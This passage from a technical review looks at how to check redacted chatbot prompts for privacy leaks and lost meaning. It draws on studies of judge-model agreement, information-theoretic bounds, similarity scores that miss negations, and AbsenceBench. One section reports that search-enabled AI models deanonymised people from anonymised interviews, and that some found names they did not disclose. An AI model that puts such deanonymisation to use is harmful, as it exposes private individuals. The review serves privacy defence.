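Agreement was perfect on whether personal data was present at all, but much lower on what the context revealed, which is the harder part of the verifier's job. For health, beliefs and similar data, the two raters disagreed only once in 127 redacted prompts, but alpha was zero because almost all the prompts were clean. A rater who never flagged anything would have done about as well. When a redactor is good, its verifier also checks mostly clean prompts, and this test has too few remaining leaks to show whether a verifier would find them.

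The second expert examined 47 disagreements between the first expert and the model about the original prompts, and attributed 42 of them to overlapping categories. Typically, the first expert had marked a student number and an e-mail address as separate identifiers, and the model had added that they could also be combined. The other five disagreements were about whether a prompt contained anything sensitive, and the second expert agreed with the model on three and with the first expert on two.

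Two of the five disagreements involved unpublished academic work. In one, the model correctly flagged the topic of an unreleased thesis, which the first expert had missed. In the other, the model wrongly treated a conference abstract as public because abstracts are written for publication. This one had not appeared yet, and a competitor could have used it. The second expert saw only the disagreements, so these figures omit any leak that both the model and the first expert missed.

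### Where human judges disagree

The failures on the difficult prompts were three requests for career advice, each of which accounts for about six percentage points of the shortfall. In the first, the user described an unusual career path. One expert thought the redacted version was vague enough, and the other thought it still fitted only one person. The second depended on a particular published paper, and the question could not be asked without it. The third described a doctoral student in Germany who worked on industrial cybersecurity and had a certain publication history. The model estimated that at least five people fitted the description, and the experts disagreed about whether it was right.

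A search of university websites might have settled the third case. The experts would have needed to agree on how much an intruder knows to settle the first. A verifier's error rate on such prompts has no firm meaning because there is no agreed right answer to score the verifier against.

In a study by Hu and colleagues, two of the paper's authors judged whether 50 prompts could identify someone through a combination of details. They always agreed with each other but agreed with the automatic rule no better than chance, mostly because the definitions differed. The humans counted a full address or phone number as identifying, while the rule counted only combinations of quasi-identifiers. When the wider definition was used for both, they agreed on 94% of the prompts. The three remaining disagreements were over banking prompts that gave an occupation, income, city, length of employment and sum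 of money. The rule flagged these prompts, but both humans thought that several people could fit each description. It is hard to tell which judgment was right without a count of the matching people in each city.

A larger study compared people and models on a looser question, how private a text is. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025) collected 250 texts from sources such as e-mails, reviews and medical questions, and asked 677 people in 45 countries to rate the texts from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private). Each text received about 55 ratings, and agreement among the people was low, with an alpha of 0.39.

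The 13 language models in the study followed the average human rating closely, but they tended to rate texts as more private, favouring 3 and 4 where people most often chose 1 or 2. A verifier with the same tendency would produce false blocks. Larger models also agreed with each other more. Alpha, the measure of agreement, was 0.83 between the two largest open models, 0.55 between two models with three and four billion parameters, and 0.13 between the two smallest.

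These ratings combine how private a text is with how easily it identifies the person it describes, and a verifier should judge the two separately. A post about depression may be intensely private but fit millions of people, while a dull description of someone's job may fit only one. A company that asks its verifier for a single privacy score will probably block the post and send the job description.

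### The implicit-identity test in *LLM-Redactor*

The most pessimistic result comes from *LLM-Redactor*, which used a small local model, Llama 3.2 3B, to judge 20 redacted texts. The original texts identify someone through roles and relationships, such as "the CFO of Acme Corp whose wife works at the competitor". The model received each redacted text along with a note of the identifying information.

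| Treatment | Texts judged still identifying |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| Pattern rules | 95% |
| Pattern rules and a name detector | 95% |
| The same, then rewording by a local model | 100% |

*LLM-Redactor* presents this as a basic limit of editing text. The relationships are the content of the prompt, so a redactor cannot remove them without making the prompt useless.

The figures do not support such a strong conclusion. The judge gave almost the same answer whatever had happened to the text, and the test included no texts that were known to be safe. A program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% in every row. The score also rose after rewording, which should have made people harder to identify or, at worst, made no difference.

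The note made the judge's task easier than an intruder's. *LLM-Redactor* gives "a senior executive whose spouse works at a competitor" as an example of a reworded text. Someone who already knows about the finance chief at Acme will recognise that person in the description, but a stranger could not. The description fits thousands of people, so the rewording meets the standard of five possible subjects.

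A three-billion-parameter model may also be too small for this judgement. The same model was one of the pair that reached an alpha of only 0.55 in the study by Meisenbacher and colleagues. The test shows that ordinary redaction leaves contextual clues, since pattern rules have nothing to match in a phrase about someone's wife, but it doesn't reliably estimate how many redacted prompts still identify a person.

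### Testing each inference separately

A better-designed test breaks each text into the separate facts that a reader could infer from it. For *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) collected 514 texts by real people, mostly e-mails from the energy company Enron and from Hillary Clinton's time as US secretary of state. They also wrote 187 confidentiality policies, such as one that keeps instructors' names private. A language model listed the facts that each text states or implies, and two people corrected the lists, which contain 8,053 facts in total. For example, if a text mentions that its writer attended a meeting at a company, its list may include the fact that the writer works there.

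A redactor edits a text to follow a policy. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, then labels each fact by whether a reader could still infer it from the redacted text. The security score is the share of sensitive facts that a reader could no longer infer, and the utility score is the share of other facts that a reader still could.

Masking sensitive words and phrases removed only 36% to 52% of the sensitive facts, depending on which model chose what to mask, so a reader could still learn many of them from the remaining text. Masking kept 73% to 85% of the harmless facts. GPT-5-mini got the highest security score, 80.9%, after two rounds of rewriting, but that version kept only 37.6% of the harmless facts. The redactors were models from 2025, so current ones may do better.

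Jeon and colleagues also tested the evaluator, which *LLM-Redactor* did not do with its judge. They gave it the original texts, where every listed fact was available, and it missed 1.45% of the facts. They then removed the evidence for each fact, and it wrongly reported 2.62% as still available. If those error rates also held for redacted texts, about 17% of sensitive facts would still be available after the best redaction, rather than the 19.1% that the evaluator found.

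The rates may not hold for redacted prompts, because redaction often leaves evidence half hidden, while in both tests it was either intact or gone. Jeon and colleagues also point out that the evaluator may have been trained on the Enron and Clinton e-mails, so it could reproduce a fact that the redacted text no longer supports. Like the judge in *LLM-Redactor*, the evaluator is also given the fact to look for. That is reasonable for a verifier, which has the original prompt, but it makes the verifier stricter than a stranger would be.

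In another of Grötzner and Tippe's experiments, GPT-4.1-nano's security score fell from 64.1% to 55.2% when it redacted a text piece by piece, without seeing what came next. A later sentence can make an earlier, harmless one revealing. They tested only single messages, so a verifier that follows their method would need to reread the earlier messages each time the user adds to a conversation.

### An intruder with a search engine

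A verifier that relies on its own memory can miss identifications that a real intruder could make by looking things up, because most people are not famous enough for a model to have learned much about them. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) gave ordinary AI systems with web search 24 anonymised interviews with scientists, and the systems linked six of the interviews to specific published works.

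Wen and Li built a larger test with known answers. They chose 822 people who had described themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum and linked to pages about themselves. A model used those pages to write an invented interview with each person, and the researchers removed the names and other direct identifiers. They then asked various models to identify the speakers.

Without search, three open-weight models named the right person in 15% to 28% of the interviews. With search, the five strongest set-ups reached 47% to 48%. High-confidence identifications were usually correct, at rates of 89% to 97% among the six strongest set-ups with search.

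Further redaction gave limited protection. Wen and Li masked named entities, such as companies and places, in a sample of interviews that attackers could identify, and 85.3% of them could still be identified by at least one attacker. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones halved average accuracy, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still identified the person. This weakens Grötzner and Tippe's argument that invented details force an intruder to verify every fact.

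The people in this test were unusually easy to find, since each had at least one public page that matched the interview. When Wen and Li examined 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had released after anonymisation, they confirmed matches for 43, or 3.4%. The rate for most users' prompts is probably closer to 3.4%, though it may be closer to this test's rate for prompts about published research, company founders or local officials.

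Grötzner and Tippe suggest the obvious improvement, which is to let the verifier search too. But a search sends details from the prompt to another outside company before anyone has decided that they are fit to send. A local copy of public registers would avoid this but cover much less. Hu and colleagues gave an attacker records to search, and its hit rate did not improve. Their records described an invented population, though, so the result is weak evidence about searching the web.

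A verifier that uses search can also fail by finding the right person but withholding the name. When Wen and Li told some attackers to respect privacy, accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, but in 37% of the responses that withheld a name, the attacker had already found it in its search results. Some set-ups never named anyone but had retrieved the right person in up to 62% of the interviews. A verifier that counts only names in the final answer would pass those texts, so it should inspect the search results as well.

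To repair a prompt, the redactor also needs to know which details exposed the person. Gu and colleagues hide one piece of text at a time and measure how much the evidence for a private attribute falls. The method takes little computation, but it can miss details that reveal the same thing. In the stent patient's message, the stent and the cardiology department both suggest heart disease, so hiding only one may not reduce the evidence much. Wen and Li instead trace which combination of details an attacker used in a successful search.

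### What a failed attack proves

If the verifier identifies the person, the redacted prompt still reveals who they are. If it fails, that shows only that this verifier couldn't identify them with these questions. A stronger model, a better search or a reader with local knowledge might succeed.

The theorem of Hu and colleagues about hit rates puts a number on this asymmetry. It is a version of Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. For one private value,

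*I* ≥ *H* − [*h*(*L*) + (1 − *L*) log₂(*V* − 1)]

Here *I* is the information, in bits, that the redacted prompt reveals about the value, and *H* is the uncertainty about the value before anyone reads the prompt. *V* is the number of possible values, and *L* is the share of guesses that are right. The term *h*(*L*) is the uncertainty about whether a guess is right, which equals −*L* log₂ *L* − (1 − *L*) log₂(1 − *L*).

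The expression in brackets is the most uncertainty that a reader with that hit rate could still have. To learn the true value, the reader would first need to know whether the guess was right, which takes *h*(*L*) bits on average. The guess is wrong with probability 1 − *L*, and finding the true value among the other *V* − 1 values then takes at most log₂(*V* − 1) bits. Any reduction in the reader's original uncertainty must have come from the text.

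For the earlier example of 100 equally likely values and a hit rate of 5%, the calculation is

6.644 − (0.286 + 0.95 × 6.629) ≈ 0.06 bits

With a hit rate of 90%, the same formula gives about 5.5 of the 6.64 bits, which is strong evidence of a leak. The bound is useful for rejecting a prompt but almost useless for approving one, because the bound at a 5% hit rate would still hold if the prompt stated the value outright and the verifier missed it.

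The evaluation by Jeon and colleagues gives an upper bound on security, although they describe it as "a practical lower bound on security". If an evaluator finds 19% of the sensitive facts, a better one may find more. Ignoring the evaluator's false alarms, the redacted texts are therefore at most 80.9% secure.

A correction for what a weak verifier misses can be far too small if it is measured on ordinary prompts. On 290 invented, unredacted prompts, the local model of Hu and colleagues recovered 49% of the values and a stronger outside model recovered 67%, a gap of 18 points. On the redacted prompts that the local model had approved, the gap was about 44 points.

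### The argument that redaction gives false comfort

Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) argue in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* that redaction offers "a misplaced sense of safety". Tools that look for fixed categories miss what the context reveals, and even the better ones cannot guarantee that a determined reader won't infer what was removed. What counts as private also depends on the situation, so no single tool can suit everyone.

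They illustrate this with three imaginary users. One wants a marathon plan but fears targeted advertising, one handles confidential company documents, and one wants help with casual emails. They think redaction suits only the third. They also reviewed 31 research papers on prompt privacy. More than three-quarters proposed methods for general use, and more than half did not discuss how the method might fail. All 11 public tools they found were also for general use.

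Ganesh and colleagues consider the best reply, which is that people will use chatbots anyway and imperfect protection is better than none. Users faced with many specialised tools might also choose not to use any. Ganesh and colleagues answer that an imperfect tool can do harm if people trust it and disclose more than they otherwise would.

If a redactor removes 90% of the secrets in a prompt, users would have to include more than ten times as many before more leaked than without the redactor. If it removes 3.1%, as Presidio did with contextual trade secrets, an increase of just over 3% would be enough. The argument is therefore strong against tools that match patterns and much weaker against a method like the codebook. Ganesh and colleagues do not measure how much people's behaviour changes, but a tenfold increase seems unlikely. This calculation counts all secrets equally, though, and a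 single leak about a merger or a patient can do more harm than many minor ones.

Their objection to general tools is harder to answer, but a codebook partly answers it because each organization can write its own rules. A hospital's might cover rare diagnoses and admission dates, and a law firm's might cover clients and pending cases. Each can then test the verifier on its own kind of prompt, as Ganesh and colleagues recommend. When the verifier fails to identify anyone, it is more accurate to report "This check found no one who could be identified" than "safe to send", because a failed attack can't prove that the prompt is safe.

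## Comparing the two prompts as wholes

A redacted prompt that identifies no one is worth sending only if the destination model can still answer the user's question. It must therefore keep the task and the facts that a good answer depends on, but the wording can change freely. The stent patient wants advice on exercise, and a good answer depends on the stent, the aspirin, the patient's rough age and the rough date of the procedure, but not on the hospital's name.

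The same kind of detail can be essential to one task and irrelevant to another. Grötzner and Tippe give examples in their instructions for a judge model. A placeholder for a city does no harm in a greeting to someone who lives there, because the user's machine can put the name back when the answer returns. But if the user asks for the top three attractions in Berlin, the model needs to know the city to answer, so putting "Berlin" back afterwards doesn't help. Presidio made a history question unanswerable in a similar way. The question was whether Russians and Siberians fled north when the Mongols invaded, and Presidio replaced the names of both peoples with a generic marker.

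Hu and colleagues originally measured preservation by how well a model could rebuild the original prompt from the redacted one and the list of private values. They now use that score only for diagnosis. Anyone with the list can perfectly rebuild a prompt full of placeholders, but the destination model may be unable to answer that prompt without the list.

Three methods compare the prompts as whole texts:

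| Method | Input | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity score | The two prompts | A number, usually between 0 and 1 | It depends heavily on shared wording, so a small edit that reverses a fact may barely lower it. |
| Judge model | The two prompts and a marking scheme | A mark, such as 1, 0.5 or 0 | The mark depends on the scheme and the model, and does not show which fact is missing. |
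| Trial run | The two prompts and a small local model's answers to both | A prediction of how well the destination model will do | The small model may ignore a detail that a stronger one would use. |

### Similarity scores

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector. Texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors *a* and *b*:

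cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The cosine similarity of the two prompts' vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. BERTScore makes a vector for each word or part of a word, pairs each vector with its closest match in the other text, and averages the pairs' similarity. Both methods are fast enough to run on an ordinary computer.

Their weakness is that the scores depend heavily on how many words the texts share. Suppose the stent patient's original prompt is "I am 67, had a stent fitted three months ago in the cardiology department of XX Hospital and take aspirin daily. I would like advice on exercise after the procedure." The table shows the word overlap between this prompt and four redacted versions. Word overlap is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either.

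| Redacted version | Word overlap | Facts the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| "I am in my sixties, had a stent fitted a few months ago and take aspirin daily. I would like advice on exercise after the procedure." | 0.68 | All present |
| The same, but with "do not take aspirin daily" | 0.64 | Aspirin reversed |
| The same as the top row, but with "had a procedure" for "had a stent fitted" | 0.61 | Stent missing |
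| "What physical activity is safe for somebody over sixty who uses aspirin every day and has a recent coronary stent?" | 0.09 | All present |

Both damaged versions would pass a threshold of 0.6, and the faithful rewrite would fail. The reversal could be dangerous, because a patient who is not taking aspirin soon after receiving a stent may need urgent medical advice rather than an exercise plan.

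The faithful rewrite's embedding similarity would not be as low as 0.09, because embeddings also reflect meaning. But *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026), an audit of similarity thresholds in systems of AI agents, found the same pattern in embeddings when it compared small edits that reversed a decision with complete restatements that kept it. Average word overlap with the original was about 0.72 for the reversals and about 0.06 for the restatements. In all 180 comparisons, the restatement moved the embedding farther than the reversal did, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3.

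When the audit controlled for word overlap, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons. Embeddings therefore register a reversal, but in ordinary editing the effect of shared words is larger. A verifier can't control for overlap this way, because the redactor determines how many words change. A single threshold will tend to pass light edits that contain a mistake, because changing a few words barely lowers the score, and to block heavy rewrites that preserve every fact, because changing most of the words lowers it a lot.

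*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) changed "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about grant money, and the two versions had a similarity score of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the score to 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) calls this problem "negation blindness" and illustrates it with "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white", which share a topic and nearly all their words. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025), the embedding model GTE-large also gave a high similarity score to a correct answer and its negation.

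A similarity score might still catch prompts that a redactor has wrecked completely, but even this use needs testing. Carpentier, Asghar and colleagues (2024), in *Preempting Text Sanitization Utility in Resource-Constrained Privacy-Preserving LLM Interactions*, rejected two embedding models, including GTE-large, because they scored heavily garbled text as similar to real English.

Length affects the score too. In *Guarding Your Conversations*, Uzor, Al-Qudah and colleagues (2025) built a "gatekeeper", a small local model that rewrites a question to remove private details before ChatGPT receives it. They tested it on 120 real health questions, with private details added by hand. The longer the question, the more similar the rewritten version was to the original. The gatekeeper may preserve long questions better, but losing a fact would also lower the score less in a long question, because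 the fact is a smaller part of the text.

Uzor and colleagues also measured the similarity between ChatGPT's answers to the original and rewritten questions. The smaller of their two gatekeepers, Phi-3.5, scored lower than the larger one, Gemma 2, on both measures, but the gap was narrower for the answers. A low score for the prompts therefore does not always mean a much worse answer. Some of the lost similarity may come from the intended removal of details that the answer never needed, such as a hospital's name.

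### A judge that reads both prompts

A judge model can consider what the facts mean for the request. Hu and colleagues gave one the original and redacted prompts and asked whether the redacted prompt alone still supported essentially the same useful and correct advice. Their rubric, or marking scheme, has three marks:

- **1:** All the information critical to the request is there. Ranges and categories are acceptable if they support the same advice.
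- **0.5:** Some critical information is missing or too vague, but the advice would still have some value.
- **0:** Critical information is missing, has become a placeholder or has changed to a wrong value.

Under these rules, the stent patient's message with "in my sixties" should score 1, and the version that denies taking aspirin should score 0, however many words it shares with the original.

The researchers used this judge to compare generalisation, placeholders and random substitution on the same 160 test prompts. Random substitution replaced each private value with another of the same type, such as "41" for "67".

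| Version | Mean mark | Probes that recovered a private value |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 1.000 | 77% to 79% |
| Generalisation | 0.431 | 0% |
| Placeholders | 0.228 | 0% |
| Random substitutes | 0.188 | 5% to 6% |

Generalisation did best, partly because of the rubric, which allows full marks for a range or category but requires a 0 when a placeholder replaces critical information. A different rubric might give placeholders some credit, because the user's machine can restore the values in the answer. That would be fair for a letter that needs a client's name, but restoring a patient's age afterwards would not help when the advice depends on it. The low mark for random substitutes is easier to defend, because a destination model that receives a wrong age may confidently give wrong advice.

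All three means are low because the test prompts are a worst case. Hu and colleagues designed them so that every quasi-identifier mattered to the answer. In another set of 120 prompts, only about 40% of the quasi-identifiers mattered on average, and generalisation scored 0.571. The results differed widely by subject:

| Subject | Mean mark for generalisation |
|---|---|
| Banking | 0.933 |
| Legal | 0.633 |
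| Medical | 0.367 |
| Travel | 0.350 |

An income or a loan amount can be replaced with a range and still support much the same advice, but a disease or a destination is often what the user is asking about, so making it vaguer removes the subject of the question. A company that handles mostly financial questions can therefore expect generalisation to remove far less meaning from its prompts than a hospital can.

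The means also don't show how the marks are spread. A mean of 0.431 over 160 prompts could come from 69 full marks and 91 zeros, or from 138 half marks and 22 zeros. A verifier has to decide about each prompt separately, and would need to make very different decisions in these two cases.

### How well the judge matches people

To check the judge, two of the paper's authors marked 40 of the prompts in all four versions, which made 160 rows. They used the same rubric and did not know which method had produced a version or what mark the judge had given. They agreed with each other fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.780.

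The Spearman rank correlation between their average marks and the judge's was 0.839, above the target of 0.8 that the researchers had set in advance. This measure is 1 when two sets of scores put everything in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Version | Mean human mark | Mean mark from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| Generalisation | 0.487 | 0.406 |
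| Placeholders | 0.144 | 0.175 |
| Random substitutes | 0.181 | 0.200 |

The correlation is good evidence that the judge can tell badly damaged prompts from intact ones, but weaker evidence about the decisions a verifier has to make. A quarter of the rows were untouched originals, which almost any judge would give full marks. Including them raises the correlation, even if the judge is much worse at telling an acceptable generalisation from a harmful one. A correlation for only the generalised prompts would be more informative.

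The judge was also harsher than the humans on generalisation, by 0.08 on average, so a verifier using it would probably stop some prompts that people would accept. On placeholders and random substitutes, the judge was slightly more lenient.

A different model may not do as well. When Hu and colleagues gave the same task to a second judge, its marks correlated at only 0.757 with the first judge's. Both judges were large models that ran outside the trust boundary, which was acceptable because the prompts were invented. In real use, the judge must run inside the boundary and is often a smaller model. The 0.839 figure cannot be assumed to hold for a smaller model without a new test.

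Even an accurate mark gives the redactor little help with repairs. A mark of 0.5 shows only that something is missing or too vague. Checking the facts one at a time would also show what to restore.

### Judging the answers instead

Grötzner and Tippe also tried automatic scoring but decided not to use it. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the original prompt, the redacted prompt and the destination model's answer to each. They used it to judge whether redaction had removed critical information and made the answer to the redacted prompt significantly less helpful. They ran the comparison in both orders and measured agreement with one human expert, again using Krippendorff's alpha.

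| Redactor | Answer to the original prompt first | Answer to the redacted prompt first |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Language model with the codebook | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The order of two answers should not affect whether information is missing, so the change from 0.66 to 0.78 is a bad sign. Grötzner and Tippe attribute the variation to usefulness being subjective. They suggest that a model may reward an answer for looking complete, while a person considers whether it solves the problem. They used human reviewers for the final evaluation.

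The order effect alone is a fairly weak reason to give up on the judge. It almost disappeared for the prompts that a language model had redacted. Agreement on a simpler question, whether one answer was much more helpful, also stayed at 0.81 or 0.82 in both orders. The low agreement on the language model's redactions is a better reason. An alpha of about 0.6 means the judge and the expert often disagreed about critical losses, whichever answer came first. Running both orders and accepting a prompt only if neither run finds a loss would reduce the effect of order, but it wouldn't correct mistakes the judge makes both times.

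The two studies reach opposite conclusions about automatic judges, but they tested different things:

| | Hu and colleagues | Grötzner and Tippe |
|---|---|---|
| Texts to compare | Two prompts | Two answers, with the prompts for reference |
| Verdict | 1, 0.5 or 0 | Yes or no |
| Human comparison | Average of two raters | One expert |
| Agreement | Rank correlation of 0.839 | Alpha of 0.60 to 0.78 |
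| Order | Original prompt first | Both orders |

Comparing the two prompts is easier than comparing the answers to them, because the prompts differ only where the redactor edited them. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a judge that compares answers must work out which differences come from redaction and which from chance. Grötzner and Tippe repeatedly instruct their judge to ignore ordinary variation in wording and content.

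The agreement figures also measure different things. A rank correlation can be perfect even if the judge always gives lower marks than people do, as long as the order is the same. Alpha counts disagreement about the verdict itself. The figures 0.839 and 0.66 therefore don't establish that one judge is better than the other.

The higher figure also isn't evidence that comparing prompts avoids the order effect, because Hu and colleagues used only one order. Order is less likely to affect their judge, since the two texts have clear labels and different roles. Reversing the order on a sample of prompts would be an easy way to check.

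The most important practical difference is when each test can run. A verifier can compare the two prompts before either is sent. Comparing the destination model's answers requires sending it the original prompt, which defeats the purpose of redaction. This test can be used to evaluate a redactor on invented or harmless prompts, but not to decide whether to send a real one.

### What people found in the answers

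In Grötzner and Tippe's study, human reviewers compared the answers to the original and redacted versions of all 127 test prompts. Two people judged each pair separately, and a third settled disagreements. They recorded a severe loss if the answer to the redacted prompt was generic, refused the request or made things up because context was missing. A moderate loss meant the answer was sound but much less precise.

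| Prompts | Codebook: severe | Codebook: moderate | Presidio: severe | Presidio: moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 127 | 18.1% | 15.0% | 22.0% | 20.5% |
| 75 everyday prompts | 16.0% | 1.3% | 17.3% | 2.7% |
| 25 dense with private data | 28.0% | 36.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% |
| 27 difficult cases | 14.8% | 33.3% | 40.7% | 29.6% |

The codebook method removed far more private information than Presidio and still did less damage overall. Presidio had fewer severe losses on the prompts dense with private data, but only four compared with seven. It also left more than half of the directly stated personal data in those prompts unredacted, which gives it an unfair advantage in a test of usefulness.

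The result for everyday prompts is more surprising. The study labeled only one of the 75 as containing anything private, yet 12 of the answers had severe losses after redaction with the codebook. Needless edits are the most likely cause. For example, one user asked how to copy a public software project called awesome-chatgpt-prompts and send changes back. The redactor changed the name to "a public repository", so the answer could explain the process but not give the exact commands. A verifier could prevent this sort of loss without reducing privacy, because the original prompt was safe to send.

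The clearest failure came from a request for technical support. The user could not activate PhotoMaster Pro X and included the licence key and an error code, ACT_005. The redactor masked the key, changed the program's name to "ImageEditor Ultimate" and kept the error code. But the code applied only to PhotoMaster, so the destination model gave generic, irrelevant advice.

Grötzner and Tippe describe this as a "semantic coupling limit", where strong privacy and high usefulness are incompatible. The example does not quite show that, because PhotoMaster Pro X appears to be a commercial product with many users, and masking the licence key may have been enough. The redactor also renamed the program to protect "confidential operational data", which seems a misjudgement. The limit is real when the program is an internal tool whose name is secret.

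Hu and colleagues express this limit in a formula:

*I*(*D*; *T*) ≤ *I*(*D*; *S*) + *I*(*X*; *T* | *S*)

Here *X* is the original prompt, *D* is the redacted prompt, *S* is the set of private values and *T* is what a good answer depends on. The left side is the information the redacted prompt carries about *T*. The first term on the right is the information the redacted prompt reveals about the private values. The second is the information the original prompt adds about *T* for someone who already knows those values.

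The proof has two steps. The redacted prompt cannot carry more information about *T* than about *T* and *S* together, and that total is the sum of its information about *S* and its information about *T* given *S*. Editing cannot add information about the task that the original lacked, so the second term is at most *I*(*X*; *T* | *S*). If nearly everything the answer needs is private, this bound is close to zero, and the redacted prompt can be useful only by revealing private values. No verifier can repair such a prompt, because every version either reveals private values or loses the information the answer needs.

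Grötzner and Tippe suggest catching cases like the error code by using cosine similarity to find edits that move far from the original meaning, then asking the user to approve them. This check would probably miss the case that prompted the idea, because "PhotoMaster Pro X" and "ImageEditor Ultimate" both sound like photo-editing programs and the rest of the message hardly changed. A judge using Hu and colleagues' rubric would have a better chance, because the rubric counts a changed value as a loss if it leads to wrong advice. The judge would still have to connect the error code to the product.

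Users may not notice such losses. Uzor and colleagues asked 39 students and staff at their university to try the gatekeeper. Each participant entered three health questions containing invented private details for each of the two local models and completed a survey after every answer, giving 234 assessments. Participants generally agreed strongly that the rewritten question kept its meaning and that the final answer showed an understanding of it.

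This result is much more favorable than the 18.1% rate of severe loss, partly because of the study's design. The participants saw their own question, the rewritten version and one answer, but not how ChatGPT would have answered the original, so they could not easily spot missing advice. They also knew they were testing a privacy filter and may have added private details that had little to do with their questions. The study shows that people found the rewritten questions acceptable, which matters for whether they would use such a tool, but it does not measure how much worse the answers were.

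Before the user study, Uzor and colleagues found that the local models sometimes added details nobody had asked for, which could obscure the question. They changed the instructions to forbid additional information. A verifier should look for additions as well as omissions, since an invented symptom can change medical advice as much as a missing one.

### A trial run on a local model

If a local model answers both prompts, a system can compare the answers before sending anything. Carpentier and colleagues tested this in 2024 with models that are now old and a form of redaction that adds random noise. The redactor replaced each word, or part of a word, with another that was usually close in meaning. A setting called ε controlled the noise, and lower values gave more privacy but did more damage to the prompt.

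The same setting could ruin one prompt and barely harm another. At ε = 500 in one experiment, a fifth of the summaries had a similarity below 0.25 to the original text, and another fifth were above 0.62. A company therefore could not choose one safe value of ε and assume that every prompt would remain useful. The trial run was meant to predict the damage to each prompt:

1. A local model with at most one billion parameters performs the task on both the original and the redacted prompt.
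2. A program measures how similar the original prompt is to the redacted prompt and to each of the local model's two results.
3. A statistical model combines these three scores with ε to predict how similar the large model's result will be to the original.
4. If the prediction is too low, the system sends nothing and gives the user the local model's answer to the original prompt.

The statistical model learns from the large model's past answers to redacted prompts, so the training does not require anyone to send an original.

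Carpentier and colleagues tried the method on 1,500 news articles, which the models summarised or translated into French. They counted a prompt as wasted if the prediction was more than 0.1 too high. In the best case, translation by Gemini 2.0 Flash, the share of wasted prompts fell from 25% when the prediction used only ε to 5% with the trial run. Their claim to save up to 20% of prompts comes from this case. With the same local model, the average saving across all the experiments was about 10%.

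Part of the best result came from having the local model correct the grammar and coherence of the redacted text before both models worked on it. Without this correction, waste fell from 25% to 13%. Waste is also loosely defined. If the system predicts a similarity of 0.90 and the result is 0.78, the prompt counts as wasted even though the translation may be usable. So although the figures show that a small model helps predict a large one's performance, a company might not have saved 20% of its spending.

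The prediction worked because noise affected small and large models in similar ways, though not to the same degree. In one summarisation experiment, the large models reached a similarity of 0.7 at ε = 650, while the small ones needed values between 1,150 and 1,750. A small model can therefore fail on a redacted prompt that a large one would handle well. A verifier that treated every failure of the local model as a loss of meaning would wrongly block many prompts, so the statistical model is necessary.

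The method is harder to apply to questions, which are the prompts that people most often need to check. A program can compare a summary or translation with the text it came from, but a question contains no such reference for its answer. Carpentier and colleagues say they know of no easy way to score question answering without a reference. Even for summaries, the method relies on similarity scores, so it may miss a summary that reverses an important fact.

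The decision to send also reveals a little about the original, because a provider that knows the rules can infer that the redacted prompt was similar enough to pass. If the original were a single word, perhaps only that word would pass, and the provider could guess that it had received the original. The researchers expect this to matter little for prompts of normal length. The same kind of leak affects any verifier that compares the redacted prompt with the original.

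A judge could compare the local model's two answers for the stent patient, although it might have the same trouble with order and chance variation as Grötzner and Tippe's judge. If the local model is weak, the comparison could also miss the loss of useful information. If the model advises the patient to start with short walks and consult a doctor whether or not the prompt mentions the stent, the two answers will match and the redacted prompt will pass. A stronger destination model might have used the stent and the procedure date to give much more specific advice.

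## Checking item by item for what was dropped

If a judge gives the whole prompt one score, that score may not show that the stent patient's aspirin is missing. A verifier can check each fact separately, but it must be given the facts to look for, because language models are much better at spotting a wrong statement than a missing one.

### Why models miss omissions

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed changes to software on GitHub. The 4,302 tests averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) each, counting both texts. The F1 score fell if a model missed a line or listed one that was still there.

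The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, averaged 71.2%. It did well on number sequences (95.4%) and poems (87.3%) but scored only 30.9% on software changes, where no model exceeded 40.0%. A simple program that compares the two texts could have solved all these tasks.

The researchers also tried the reverse with three of the models, inserting lines from *Harry Potter* into poems and software changes. On the poems, all three scored nearly 99.5% at finding the inserted lines, but only 73.5%, 32.8% and 30.2% at finding removed ones. Part of this gap must come from the choice of lines, because a sentence about Harry Potter is conspicuous in a poem. But the gap is very large, and Fu and colleagues suggest that the way the models work also contributes. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to pick out the relevant parts of its input, and a removed line leaves nothing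 to pick out.

To test this explanation, they put a marker wherever they had removed a line. One marker was the words "missing line" in angle brackets, and the other was a row of ten underscores.

| Model | No marker | "Missing line" | Underscores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 83.3% | 81.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 62.1% | 54.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5% | 52.1% | 46.5% |

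Even the underscores helped every model, although they don't indicate what the missing text said. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also show where to look and how many lines to find.

The models did worse when fewer lines were missing. That is a bad sign for verifiers, since a careful redactor may drop only one important fact. But the models did better on shorter poems, and most prompts are short. A current model would probably notice if the redactor dropped the aspirin from the stent patient's two sentences. The risk is greater when a user pastes in a contract or a long case history.

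### Visible placeholders and silent deletions

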